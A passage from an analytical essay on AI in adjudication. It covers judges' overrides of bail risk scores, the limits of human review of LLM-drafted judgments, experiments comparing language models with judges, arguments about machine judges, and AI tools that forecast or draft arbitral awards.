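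Someone who stays in jail has no chance to miss court, so nobody knows how the people a judge detained would have behaved. But the city assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the people whom lenient judges released to estimate how those whom strict judges detained would have acted.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15 per cent increase. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random ones. These judges replaced too many correct recommendations with wrong decisions. The remaining 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm.

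The successful judges differed from the weaker ones in how they handled information the tool did not use. They did not override the tool more often, and the defendants they chose were no different on the information it did use. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs such as a threat to a witness. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to race, while the successful judges paid more attention to mental health, addiction and financial resources.

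A court would have had trouble identifying the better reviewers in advance. Their years of experience and political affiliations were similar to their colleagues', although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The AI Act requires courts to choose overseers with the necessary competence, and these results suggest that a judge's seniority would be a poor guide to that competence.

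Judges in the city studied generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. The law also required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers had a clear standard for judging their decisions. A judge who hears witnesses for two days may learn more information that a tool lacks, but nobody can check her judgment against a later arrest record.

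### Modest influence and poor oversight

From studies like these, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite the trial's null result, the high override rates and the declining use of the scores in Virginia. Laboratory work is consistent with this conclusion. In one experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their own prediction in only 7 per cent of cases.

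"Modest" may understate the effect found in some of the observational evidence. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). If 40 per cent of offenders would otherwise have gone to jail, that ratio implies that about 30 per cent would with the tools in use. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trial deserves more weight.

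The conclusion about over-reliance is less certain, because some judges can show automation bias even in a court where overrides are common. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues found that release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detain. Part of the drop may reflect the higher score shown to the judge, but it suggests that the advice itself changed some decisions, as it did in Kentucky.

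Ben Green, a critic of how governments use algorithms, was much more pessimistic about human oversight. In a 2022 article quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues' *Humanwashing* (2026), he argued that oversight policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can supervise algorithmic decisions effectively. He wrote that people often cannot, so the policies fail and also let agencies adopt flawed tools and escape accountability for the harm, since a human nominally made the decision.

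In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. As a group, they made the predictions less accurate by adjusting them.

Green and the *Man and Machine* review seem to disagree because Green examines whether people can supervise a machine, while the review examines how much a machine changes what people do. A judge uses the tool poorly by ignoring a good score or by accepting a bad one. The table shows four invented judges who each review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The second judge ignores the tool and makes mistakes in 20 per cent of cases, whether or not the tool was right.

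| Judge | Overrides | Errors fixed | Correct results spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ignores the tool | 260 | 80 | 180 | 200 |
| Overrides with poor aim | 75 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| Overrides with good aim | 39 | 30 | 9 | 79 |

A court staffed by judges of the first two types would show many overrides, moderate influence and no sign of uniform deference. Its oversight would still be ineffective, because half its judges would catch nothing and the others would do more harm than good. Court-wide averages can hide both failures. Even a study of one judge may miss them if she defers when tired and overrides when a case makes her angry.

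Green's claim goes too far if it means that nobody can oversee an algorithm effectively. A tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did so, with the same reports and powers as the rest. The claim is much more convincing as a criticism of policies that assign oversight to every judge and treat a judge's signature as proof that she has done it. A court cannot defend a flawed tool by pointing to human review unless it knows that its own reviewers improve the results.

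Wilson and colleagues also draw on a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. It did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, and better than the human alone when the human was better. This comparison does not support Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. If a judge alone errs in 20 per cent of cases, a machine in 5 per cent, and the two together in 10 per cent, the pair does worse than the machine, but the parties are still better off than with the judge alone.

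Where the law allows only a human to decide, the relevant comparison is between human judgment with and without the machine's help. The machine's performance on its own becomes directly relevant only once a legislature considers letting it decide by itself.

### From a score to a draft

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded document generation from their review, so their finding on over-reliance does not cover drafts written by a language model. The other court studies discussed here also concern scores or simple recommendations. Applying them to drafted judgments requires some inference. Drafts differ from scores and recommendations most in the work they leave for the judge.

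A bail judge can ignore a score of 4 out of 6 without doing extra work, because she can go back to the way she decided cases before the tool arrived, as judges did in Kentucky and apparently in Virginia. A judge who ignores a draft judgment has to write one herself. If she needs ten minutes to read a draft in the rent claim, but two hours to read the file and another hour to write new reasons, accepting the draft saves her nearly three hours. The fading influence that researchers found with scores is therefore a poor reason to expect judges to rely less on drafts over time.

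The same difference in effort probably changes which errors reviewers make. With scores, judges in the mid-Atlantic city erred mainly by overriding too many correct recommendations. With drafts, *w* should be low, because few judges will rewrite a sound draft without good reason. But *d* may also be low, because a judge has to do most of the work to find out that a draft is wrong. If she fixes only 10 per cent of errors and wrongly changes 0.5 per cent of correct drafts, a 10 per cent error rate falls to 9.45 per cent, so her review passes the test but barely reduces errors.

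A judge who reviews drafts without opening the case file can catch only some of their errors. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 drafts are wrong. Twenty contradict themselves or get a sum wrong, 30 depend on an invented or misread ruling, and 50 omit or misstate something in the evidence. If she reads every draft closely and looks up every citation, she can catch the first two kinds, 50 in all. She cannot catch the other 50, because a draft that omits a tenant's email, for example, gives no hint that the email exists.

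Suppose a better version of the tool makes no mistakes about rulings. Only 70 drafts are wrong, and the judge catches 20 of them. Her detection rate has fallen from 50 per cent to 29 per cent, although she works exactly as before. Fifty wrong judgments still reach the parties, as many as with the older tool, because the new version avoids only mistakes she would have caught. She also finds a mistake in only one draft in 50, down from one in 20, and may conclude that close reading is no longer worth the time.

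Drafts have an advantage over scores because they include reasons a judge can test. A judge who doubts a score has only her own impression to set against it. A draft, however, has to include the rule under which, for example, an email does not count as notice, and a judge who knows tenancy law may see at once that the rule is wrong. Reviewers could therefore be better at correcting errors of interpretation in a draft than errors of prediction in a score. But fluent reasons with real citations can also mislead a judge into accepting a result she would have rejected without them.

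Albright's work suggests that the form of the output matters too. Kentucky judges changed their decisions when a risk level they could already see came with advice, and a draft goes further by supplying the order itself. It is less clear whether a draft also shields judges from blame. English judges remain fully accountable for any output they use, which should make following a tool less comfortable. But if a judge's court has approved the tool and her colleagues sign its drafts, she may feel more exposed to blame when she departs from a draft than when she accepts it.

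The better bail judges did well because they used information that the tool left out. A language model can read the same file as the judge, including letters, witness statements and medical reports that a nine-factor score ignores. When a claim is decided on paper, the judge may have no information that the model lacks, and she can then improve on it only by reading more accurately or understanding the law better. If she has held a hearing, she can add what she heard there, such as the tenant's own account of how he complained.

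Wilson and colleagues report that Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people and AI reduced performance on tasks of deciding but improved it on tasks of creating. This may bear on drafting, since a judgment involves both. If a judge has already reached her decision, as Birss had when he used ChatGPT in 2023, the draft is mostly a writing task, and the research gives some reason for optimism. If she opens the draft before forming a view, she is reviewing a decision, and the less encouraging results apply.

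The Quebec award and the Indian insolvency ruling show that reviewers sometimes miss errors in text. But we can't use such cases to estimate how often reviewers catch errors in drafts, because the corrections a judge makes before signing rarely become public.

Measuring that rate is harder for judgments than for bail, where researchers can compare the score with whether the defendant turned up in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the legal correctness of an opinion has no comparably clear benchmark. Two competent judges may disagree about whether a flat was seriously defective, so before researchers can tell whether a reviewer fixed an error, they have to persuade other lawyers that there was one. Judges also have trouble identifying errors in their daily work. A judge who signed a wrong draft may never learn of it unless a party appeals, and so has little chance to become a better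 reviewer.

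## Should a machine that decides well be allowed to decide?

The better a machine decides, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on it. If a language model decided rent claims better than the average judge, rules that reserve the decision for a judge would deny some tenants and landlords the result they were entitled to. Anyone defending those rules would then have to show that litigants have a right to something besides the correct result. Whether models decide well depends partly on what "well" means, and experiments that put models in the judge's place have measured different things.

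### Two experiments on judges, repeated with models

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They wrote fictitious briefs about one easily understood legal issue. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent and whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which had no legal bearing on the appeal. Each judge saw one of the four combinations. Comparing the groups shows what influenced the judges, even if nobody knows which decision was right.

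The defendant's portrayal had a large effect on the judges' decisions. The weak precedent had no detectable effect, according to a summary quoted in *Decision-making* (Bownds, 2017). *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges. Unlike the judges, GPT-4o was strongly affected by precedent but not by the defendant's portrayal. Law students had shown the same pattern as GPT-4o in the same experiment.

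Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o act more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy, but neither approach worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by the model Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

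In a second experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law should govern a claim over a car accident. Suppose two people who both live in Kansas collide in Nebraska. A court in Wyoming applies a fixed rule, the law of the place of the accident, so Nebraska law governs. A court in South Dakota applies a looser standard and looks for the state with the most significant connection to the dispute, which is probably Kansas. Klerman and Spamann varied the court, the places, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant attracted sympathy. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges or that the rule constrained them more than the standard.

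Posner described a repeat of this experiment with AI models in an April 2026 lecture. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both much stronger than GPT-4o. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the governing rules without a mistake.

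| Case | Who decided | Did the law affect the result? | Did sympathy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | Federal judges | No detectable effect | Yes |
| War crimes appeal | Law students | Yes | No |
| War crimes appeal | GPT-4o | Yes, strongly | No |
| Car accident | Federal judges | Weak evidence at best | No evidence of it |
| Car accident | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, in every version | No |

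Sympathy moved the judges in only one of the two experiments, so together they do not support a simple contrast between judges who are swayed by sympathy and models that are not. Models are not always immune either. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested several models for the "virtuous victim effect", the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them, and found it elevated.

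The experiments also differ in how well they can measure correctness. The war crimes case had no predetermined correct answer. A judge may have good reasons to depart from a weak precedent, so GPT-4o's consistency in following it shows that the model is predictable but doesn't show that it was right. In the accident case, the researchers counted an answer as an error if it departed from their reading of the law. That is a fair test of Wyoming's rule, but South Dakota's standard gives judges discretion, and some of their "errors" may have been exercises of it.

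Posner and Saran themselves think GPT-4o did worse than the judges. In a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Norton and the law professor Rapoport, they call the apparent weakness of human judges "actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. This ability matters, but the war crimes experiment is a poor example of it. If a likeable defendant wins his appeal and an unpleasant one loses on the same facts, it is hard to see how the judges decided wisely. A better test would vary how much harm the precedent does and measure whether judges depart from it more often when the harm is greater.

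Their other argument is that GPT-4o decided like the students, so unless students are better judges than professionals, the model is a worse judge. But experience could make judges better at questioning witnesses or running a trial without making them better at an exercise on paper. The students may have done this task more carefully.

### Accurate, consistent, correct

Claims that a machine "outperforms" judges usually concern one of three properties. Accuracy means agreeing with a benchmark, such as whether a released defendant came back to court. Consistency means treating similar cases alike. Legal correctness means reaching the result that the law, properly interpreted, requires on the facts. A machine can have any of these without the others. Robodebt, for example, was consistent, but the debts it calculated were unlawful.

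*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, shows how easily accuracy can be mistaken for correctness. It used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark because nobody knows the correct one. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the study infers that the models are closer to any plausible correct sentence.

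The inference can fail when the judges' average is far from the right sentence. Suppose five judges would give the same offender 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their mean is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4. A model that gives 5 years differs from it by only 1. But if the right sentence is 8 years, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by an average of 2.8.

The evidence on consistency is stronger, and it reflects poorly on judges. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which releases a defendant without payment, and a secured bond, which requires payment. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for short chains of yes-or-no questions, about matters such as age and earlier warrants, that would reproduce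 the decisions. They set aside cases that no such chain could explain. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the chains reproduced at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions.

Each magistrate seemed to follow a different formula, however. When the researchers matched similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier decisions 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed with each other only about 55 per cent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Manchanda and colleagues call 55 per cent close to random guessing. It may be worse, because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, and two magistrates refusing at random at that rate would agree 71 per cent of the time. Either some magistrates were much more willing to release people than others, or the matched cases were more evenly split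 between release and refusal than the rest.

A defendant in Houston therefore has good reason to care which magistrate is on duty. Using one formula for everybody would remove that element of chance, but someone would have to choose the formula. If one magistrate is lenient with young defendants and another is strict, we cannot tell from the data which is right. A legislature could settle the matter with a guideline, without a machine judge.

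The cases that no formula explained are an argument for keeping people involved. They made up 2 to 33 per cent of decisions, depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the records for a sample of them, and every one involved a mistake in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. Software that used only the database would have missed all of this. A language model given the whole record might catch some of it.

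Models are also fairly consistent with each other. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement among humans than among models, even across model families, settings and prompts. This is an improvement on older systems. When the legal scholar Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT in 2,000 wordings each, the answers changed with the wording. But *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* found significant differences between models, and between runs of the same model, so consistency seems to depend on the task.

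Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because they learn from much of the same text. When models differ, choosing one can mean choosing a legal doctrine, so a court that replaced its model with a newer version might change contract law without anyone having argued the case. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes this as a choice among competing philosophies of contract, and suggests that parties who expect AI to help decide their disputes name a "model of record" in advance. Rizner works for a company that sells legal AI, but his point does not obviously serve its interests.

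### The case for machine judges

Eugene Volokh, an American legal scholar, made the best-known argument for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposed that we assess judges only by their output. Expert readers would compare opinions written by a machine and by human judges without knowing which was which. If the machine's were at least as persuasive, Volokh saw no good reason to refuse it the job. We let people drive or practise medicine because they do it well, though few of us could explain what happens in their heads.

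Volokh's test was a thought experiment in 2019. Posner now says that AI systems write polished opinions that readers have difficulty telling from human ones, so a model might soon pass a version of the test, if none has already. But rewarding persuasion is risky, because an opinion that leaves out the tenant's email may persuade a panel that has not read the file. The test is much more demanding if the panel must first decide each case itself.

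*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that a legitimate interpretation of law takes "something more" than putting words on a page, and that supporters of language models have no plausible account of what that is. Volokh could answer that his opponents must provide the account, since they claim that something more is needed.

Delay and inconsistency are more practical arguments for letting a machine decide. A contested claim can take more than a year, as in Estonia, and some people with small claims never sue because of the time and cost. They may get no ruling unless a machine provides one. But this does not show that the machine's ruling should be final. Hiring more judges would also shorten the wait, though governments have mostly declined to pay for them. A machine could also give a fast first ruling and leave a later one to a human judge.

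Sir Geoffrey Vos, formerly the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, has suggested that machines start with minor and largely mechanical decisions, provided the parties know when a machine has decided and can appeal to a human judge. England already has something like this. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes how an algorithm in the online service for money claims sets the instalments when a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay. Either side may ask a judge to reconsider.

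Setting instalments suits software because the defendant has already admitted the debt, and a mistake is easy to see and undo. It is harder to say which other decisions are mechanical. Simple arithmetic is not enough, as Robodebt showed when it divided annual income by 26 on a false assumption about how people earn. A decision should be called mechanical only when nobody disputes the facts or the meaning of the rule.

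Some theories of law seem to leave their supporters little room to object to machine judges. Textualists hold that judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, whatever its authors hoped to achieve. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that predictability is textualism's only real goal. If so, a textualist offered a new country with a far more predictable machine judge would have to accept the offer, and anyone who finds this dystopian must be relying on moral reasons that textualism claims to do without.

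The argument succeeds against textualists who care only about predictability, but many textualists also want to keep unelected people from making law. A machine might not prevent that, since whoever trains the model influences how it reads the statute. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also reject the claim that language models would make judging more objective by supplying evidence of what legal words mean.

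### Objections that a perfect machine would leave standing

Meliniotis expects hallucinations and misread evidence to be temporary problems, and he wants an objection to machine decisions that will still apply once those problems are solved. If a machine always reached the result that the law requires on the true facts, arguments about error, bias and invented citations would disappear. That assumption makes sense only where the law has a single right answer, which is true of most interest calculations but doubtful for many criminal sentences. In cases that could go either way, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

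Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, rejected machine judges in June 2026 mainly because they lack "an ability to empathise with human beings". According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter as well as logic. If they matter because they lead to better decisions, a machine that always decided correctly would make them unnecessary. Empathy might help a judge see why a tenant with no heating emailed at night and never thought to send a registered letter, but a machine that correctly accepted the email would serve him just as well. Sumption's objection holds only if empathy has some value to the tenant apart from its effect on the ruling.

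In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make an argument against machine judges that would apply even if the machines were always right. They argue from democratic equality that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, so that the judge and the judged could in principle change places. A juror who convicts someone of theft knows that she could one day stand trial under the same law. A machine is never in that position because it has nothing to lose under any law.

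The argument is strongest for criminal trials, its main example. It is weaker when the person deciding could never be in the position of the party being judged, as when an official who will never be poor decides a benefit claim or a judge decides a dispute between two companies. Legislators have to live under the laws they pass, and we still expect a separate person to apply those laws to each case. This counts against the possible reply that the people who approve the machine have to live under its decisions.

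Meliniotis's own objection concerns responsibility. He separates the virtues that one hopes for in a judge, such as wisdom and empathy, from two conditions that a process must meet before the state may enforce its result:

- a responsible human author, who can own the decision as his or her judgment and answer for it;
- enough supervision by the courts that a judge can treat the result as a legal determination and is not merely asked to ratify it.

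A perfect machine fails the first condition because it holds no beliefs about what justice requires and cannot answer to anyone. Meliniotis distinguishes being responsible from being liable. Judges are immune from claims for damages so that they can decide freely, but a named person has still undertaken to answer for the reasons and the result.

Meliniotis's argument is somewhat circular, because it defines adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment, which already excludes machines. A functionalist, who cares about what a system does and not what it is made of, will reject the definition. The functionalist can also point out that a person could take responsibility for a system as a whole. A court president, for example, might publish the machine's rules, answer for them in public, and withdraw them when they fail. Meliniotis calls attributing responsibility in this way a legal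 fiction, but courts already enforce payment orders that no judge has considered, and the debtor's chance to object seems to make that tolerable.

His argument about scale is more convincing. Human bias is spread across many judges, each of whom must disclose conflicts of interest, and a party can challenge any of them. A single model applies the same bias to every case. Suppose one judge in twenty wrongly believes that an email can never be valid notice. About one in twenty tenants who relied on an email will lose for that reason, and the disagreement will show in other judges' rulings. If a model makes the same error, all of those tenants lose, and a court of appeal sees no conflicting rulings to suggest a problem. As with Robodebt, though, a shared mistake is easier to trace once somebody has found it.

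Accuracy would not settle who controls the machine either. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, has argued that people must have access to a human judge. Judicial independence is a good reason for her view. The state is a party to every criminal trial and benefit dispute. If it also buys, updates and switches off the machine that decides these cases, a citizen who sues the state has only its word that the machine is still accurate. A human judge with secure tenure can rule against the government that pays her. An independent body could run the machine instead, which would reduce the problem, but it would need people whom litigants can trust and challenge.

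In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguished equitable justice, which adapts general principles to the person in court, from codified justice, which applies standard rules to everyone. They expected AI to gradually shift courts towards codified justice, and people to start valuing what machines are good at.

The invented tenancy statute shows how that could happen. It lowers the rent when a flat has a "serious defect", a phrase that takes judgment to apply. A legislature that wants machines to handle rent claims might replace the phrase with "an indoor temperature below 16 degrees for five consecutive days". The machine could then apply the statute correctly every time, but a tenant with a newborn baby and four days at 10 degrees would lose. Checking the machine's decisions against the law would not reveal this loss, because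 the law would have changed. The change might still be better for most tenants, since they would know in advance what they owe. But the legislature should make that choice openly, and not to suit the software.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considered several justifications for such a right against the state, including people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of decisions, and the imbalance of power. He concluded that none of them supports a general right, and on the evidence he tentatively favoured a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A right to a human decision does little for someone who complains of an inaccurate or badly reasoned decision, because people make those too.

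Posner objects that AI systems cannot reliably explain their decisions, because the reasons they give may not be what produced the answer. The same is true of some judges. In the war crimes experiment, the judges responded to the defendant's character, which they could not properly give as a reason in a judgment.

Huq's argument is persuasive for claims in which both sides only want the right figure quickly. It is less persuasive when the state punishes someone or takes away a child, because the arguments from equality and responsibility are strongest in those cases and have little to do with calibration. A right to a human judge in those cases, but not in disputes over airline delays, would be easier to justify than a universal right.

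### Would people accept the rulings?

Sumption also predicted that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human being. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested a related idea by asking survey participants to rate the fairness of invented proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the proceedings before a human judge as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret.

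The participants' reasons gave Sumption less support. They preferred human judges more because they doubted that the AI would be accurate and thorough than because they were concerned about dignity or the chance to speak. If so, acceptance of AI judges could rise as the machines prove accurate and thorough, and fall again after a scandal like Robodebt.

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2022), by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, found a similar preference in two experiments with 1,822 participants. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court when a human would decide. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases, which fits the suggestion that mechanical decisions should be automated first.

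Both studies date from before most people had used a capable language model, and their participants only imagined a case, with nothing of their own at stake. The studies therefore can't show how a tenant feels after a machine has ordered him to pay 3,000 euros. Research on procedural justice, which Meliniotis cites, suggests that people accept losing more readily when they believe the decision-maker listened to them. Researchers can test whether a machine can give that impression, but a survey can't answer the moral question of whether it should if nobody is listening.

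### What an appeal to a human can repair

Vos's condition, an appeal to a human judge, seems to combine the machine's speed with a person's judgment. Manchanda and colleagues also insist that people need recourse to a human when an algorithm is wrong or when the data about them are wrong. But like any human review, an appeal improves accuracy less as the machine gets better.

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 (2 per cent) wrong, while human judges err in 6 per cent of cases. The losing parties appeal in 1,000 cases, 50 of which the machine got wrong. If the judges decide all 1,000 appeals afresh, they correct 47 of the 50 errors but wrongly overturn 57 of the 950 correct rulings, so the total number of errors rises from 200 to 210. Judges who changed a ruling only when they found a clear mistake would do better, but they would also come closer to approving whatever the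 machine decided.

Ten extra errors in 10,000 may be acceptable if the appeal has other benefits, and it does answer several of the objections. A judge who hears the claim afresh is a responsible author in Meliniotis's sense, and she could herself be a tenant. She can listen to the person who lost, and she can rule against the state as long as the state does not control whether she hears the case. These benefits depend on people being able to afford the appeal and on the judge starting from the file. If she starts from the machine's reasons, she is mostly reviewing its decision instead of deciding the claim herself.

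An appeal does much less to counter the drift towards codified justice. The judge has to apply the statute as it stands, so the tenant with the newborn baby loses again. But the judge can object to the result, which none of the models in these experiments had the chance to do. Norton, the bankruptcy judge, says that when the law compels a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it", but may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers before she rules that they may regret the precedent they are asking for, and suggests that they settle.

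Norton also says that she has often expected to rule one way and ruled the other after hearing the evidence. Judges gain that kind of experience by deciding ordinary cases. If machines decided all small claims, the first rent dispute a new judge hears might be an appeal from a party who insists that the machine is wrong.

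## Who supervises AI that predicts or drafts arbitral awards?

Because arbitration rests on the parties' consent, two companies in a dispute can agree to a good deal of automation without waiting for a legislature to decide whether a machine may judge them. Lawyers and investors already use software to forecast how arbitrators will rule. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private disputes, has also offered software that drafts the award.

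### How software forecasts an award

To build a predictor, developers turn each past award into a row of data that records the result (the label) and facts about the case (the features), such as the kind of contract, the sum claimed and the names of the arbitrators. They use a statistical model to find which combinations of features went with each result, then to estimate the chance of each result in a new case. A language model can estimate these chances directly from the parties' submissions.

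Choosing the label is hard because "win" can be defined in different ways. If a claimant asks for 10 million dollars, receives 1 million and pays its lawyers 1.5 million, it has won in the sense that the tribunal found the respondent liable, but it has lost money. Features can also mislead if developers take the facts from the award, because arbitrators write it after deciding and tend to dwell on the facts that support their result. A model tested on such texts will seem more accurate than it would be when a claimant has to decide whether to file.

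Much of the interest in prediction concerns investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor claims compensation from a government, usually under a treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence and the practice of investor-state arbitration*, a British Institute of International and Comparative Law post based on his November 2023 talk, Yarik Kryvoi called prediction the biggest opportunity for AI in this field. One of the institute's studies, covering more than 400 cases and more than 70 annulment decisions, reported how long proceedings last, what they cost and how much tribunals award. Another examined which grounds for annulment succeed.

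Such studies can show a lawyer which arguments tend to fail, but they do not test prediction. A test would require the model to forecast cases it had not seen, and someone to count the correct forecasts. Kryvoi offered no such count and gave reasons to expect a modest one. Tribunals apply open-ended standards such as "fair and equitable treatment", every case has its own political setting, and no court of appeal makes tribunals agree with each other.

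### What 70 per cent accuracy is worth

Suppose respondents win 65 per cent of the cases in some field. Anyone who always predicts a win for the respondent will be right in 65 of every 100 cases without reading any of them. A model that is 70 per cent accurate will be right in only five more. The table shows how such a model might perform in 1,000 invented cases.

| | Claimant won | Respondent won |
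|---|---|---|
| Model predicted the claimant | 140 | 90 |
| Model predicted the respondent | 210 | 560 |

The model is right in 700 cases, but it predicts defeat for 210 of the 350 claimants who won. An investor who backed only the predicted winners would turn away 60 per cent of the claims that succeeded. Still, 140 of the 230 predicted winners did succeed, or 61 per cent, compared with 35 per cent of all claims. That higher rate is useful to an investor choosing among hundreds of claims, but much less useful to a claimant who has only one.

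The awards in the training data may also be a poor sample of disputes, because many disputes settle. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 claims are strong, with an 80 per cent chance of success, and the other 600 are weak, with a 30 per cent chance. If arbitrators decided all of them, claimants would win half. But respondents prefer to settle claims they expect to lose, so suppose they settle 300 of the strong ones and 100 of the weak ones. Claimants then win 230 of the 600 claims that arbitrators decide, or 38 per cent. A model trained on these awards may accurately predict the outcomes of disputes that reach an award but still mislead a claimant who has not yet filed, because it ignores the chance of a good settlement.

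Companies often keep their awards confidential, which makes the sample harder to correct because an outside developer does not know how the missing awards differ from the published ones. An institution can train a model on awards in its own archive that nobody else has, but outsiders then cannot check the model against those awards.

Kryvoi's example of bias is a state that often loses because it cannot afford good lawyers. A model may treat those losses as normal and predict more of them. Even an accurate forecast could do harm if it encourages investors to sue that state or leads the state to pay out on weak claims.

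### Influence without a ruling

A software forecast can end a claim before anyone has appointed an arbitrator. Suppose a claim for 1 million dollars would cost 300,000 to bring, and the claimant needs a litigation funder, an investor who pays the costs in return for a share of the winnings. With a 40 per cent chance of success, the claim is worth 400,000 dollars on average, 100,000 more than it costs to bring. With a 25 per cent chance, it is worth 250,000, less than it costs. If the true chance is 40 per cent but the software predicts 25 per cent, the funder declines and the claimant may have to give up or settle for a low sum.

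Forecasts can also affect who decides, because in many three-member tribunals each side appoints one arbitrator. Kryvoi mentions Lex Machina, a tool for domestic litigation that analyses how a particular judge has ruled in similar cases. Parties could use the same method to choose arbitrators, but most arbitrators have few published awards. If an arbitrator has ruled for the claimant in 8 of 12 awards, a standard calculation puts her underlying rate between about 39 and 86 per cent, without accounting for the kinds of cases she was given. An arbitrator who knows that parties choose by such figures also has a reason to consider how her rulings will affect her own.

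Governments have the same incentive as companies to use forecasts. Deeks (2020), in *High-Tech International Law*, argued that forecasting tools could help a state's lawyers advise more accurately on how an arbitral panel will rule, and that sceptical lawyers might adopt them because their foreign counterparts had. She expected cheap tools to help weaker states, but advanced tools to widen the gap between weaker and stronger ones. Language models have since made some forecasting cheap, but having a large archive of awards is still an advantage.

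Hardly anyone except the user checks AI forecasts of arbitral awards. A forecast that a funder buys for itself does not help anyone decide the case, so it probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The funder can compare its forecasts with results only for the claims it funded, because it rarely learns whether the claims it refused would have won.

### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

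The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened their AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. At first it took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. The association developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. According to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026), they trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards.

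The AI Arbitrator therefore learns from the same kind of material as a predictor and shares some of its weaknesses. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), warned that past awards carry the biases of the arbitrators who made them, and that a system trained on them could suppress new legal arguments.

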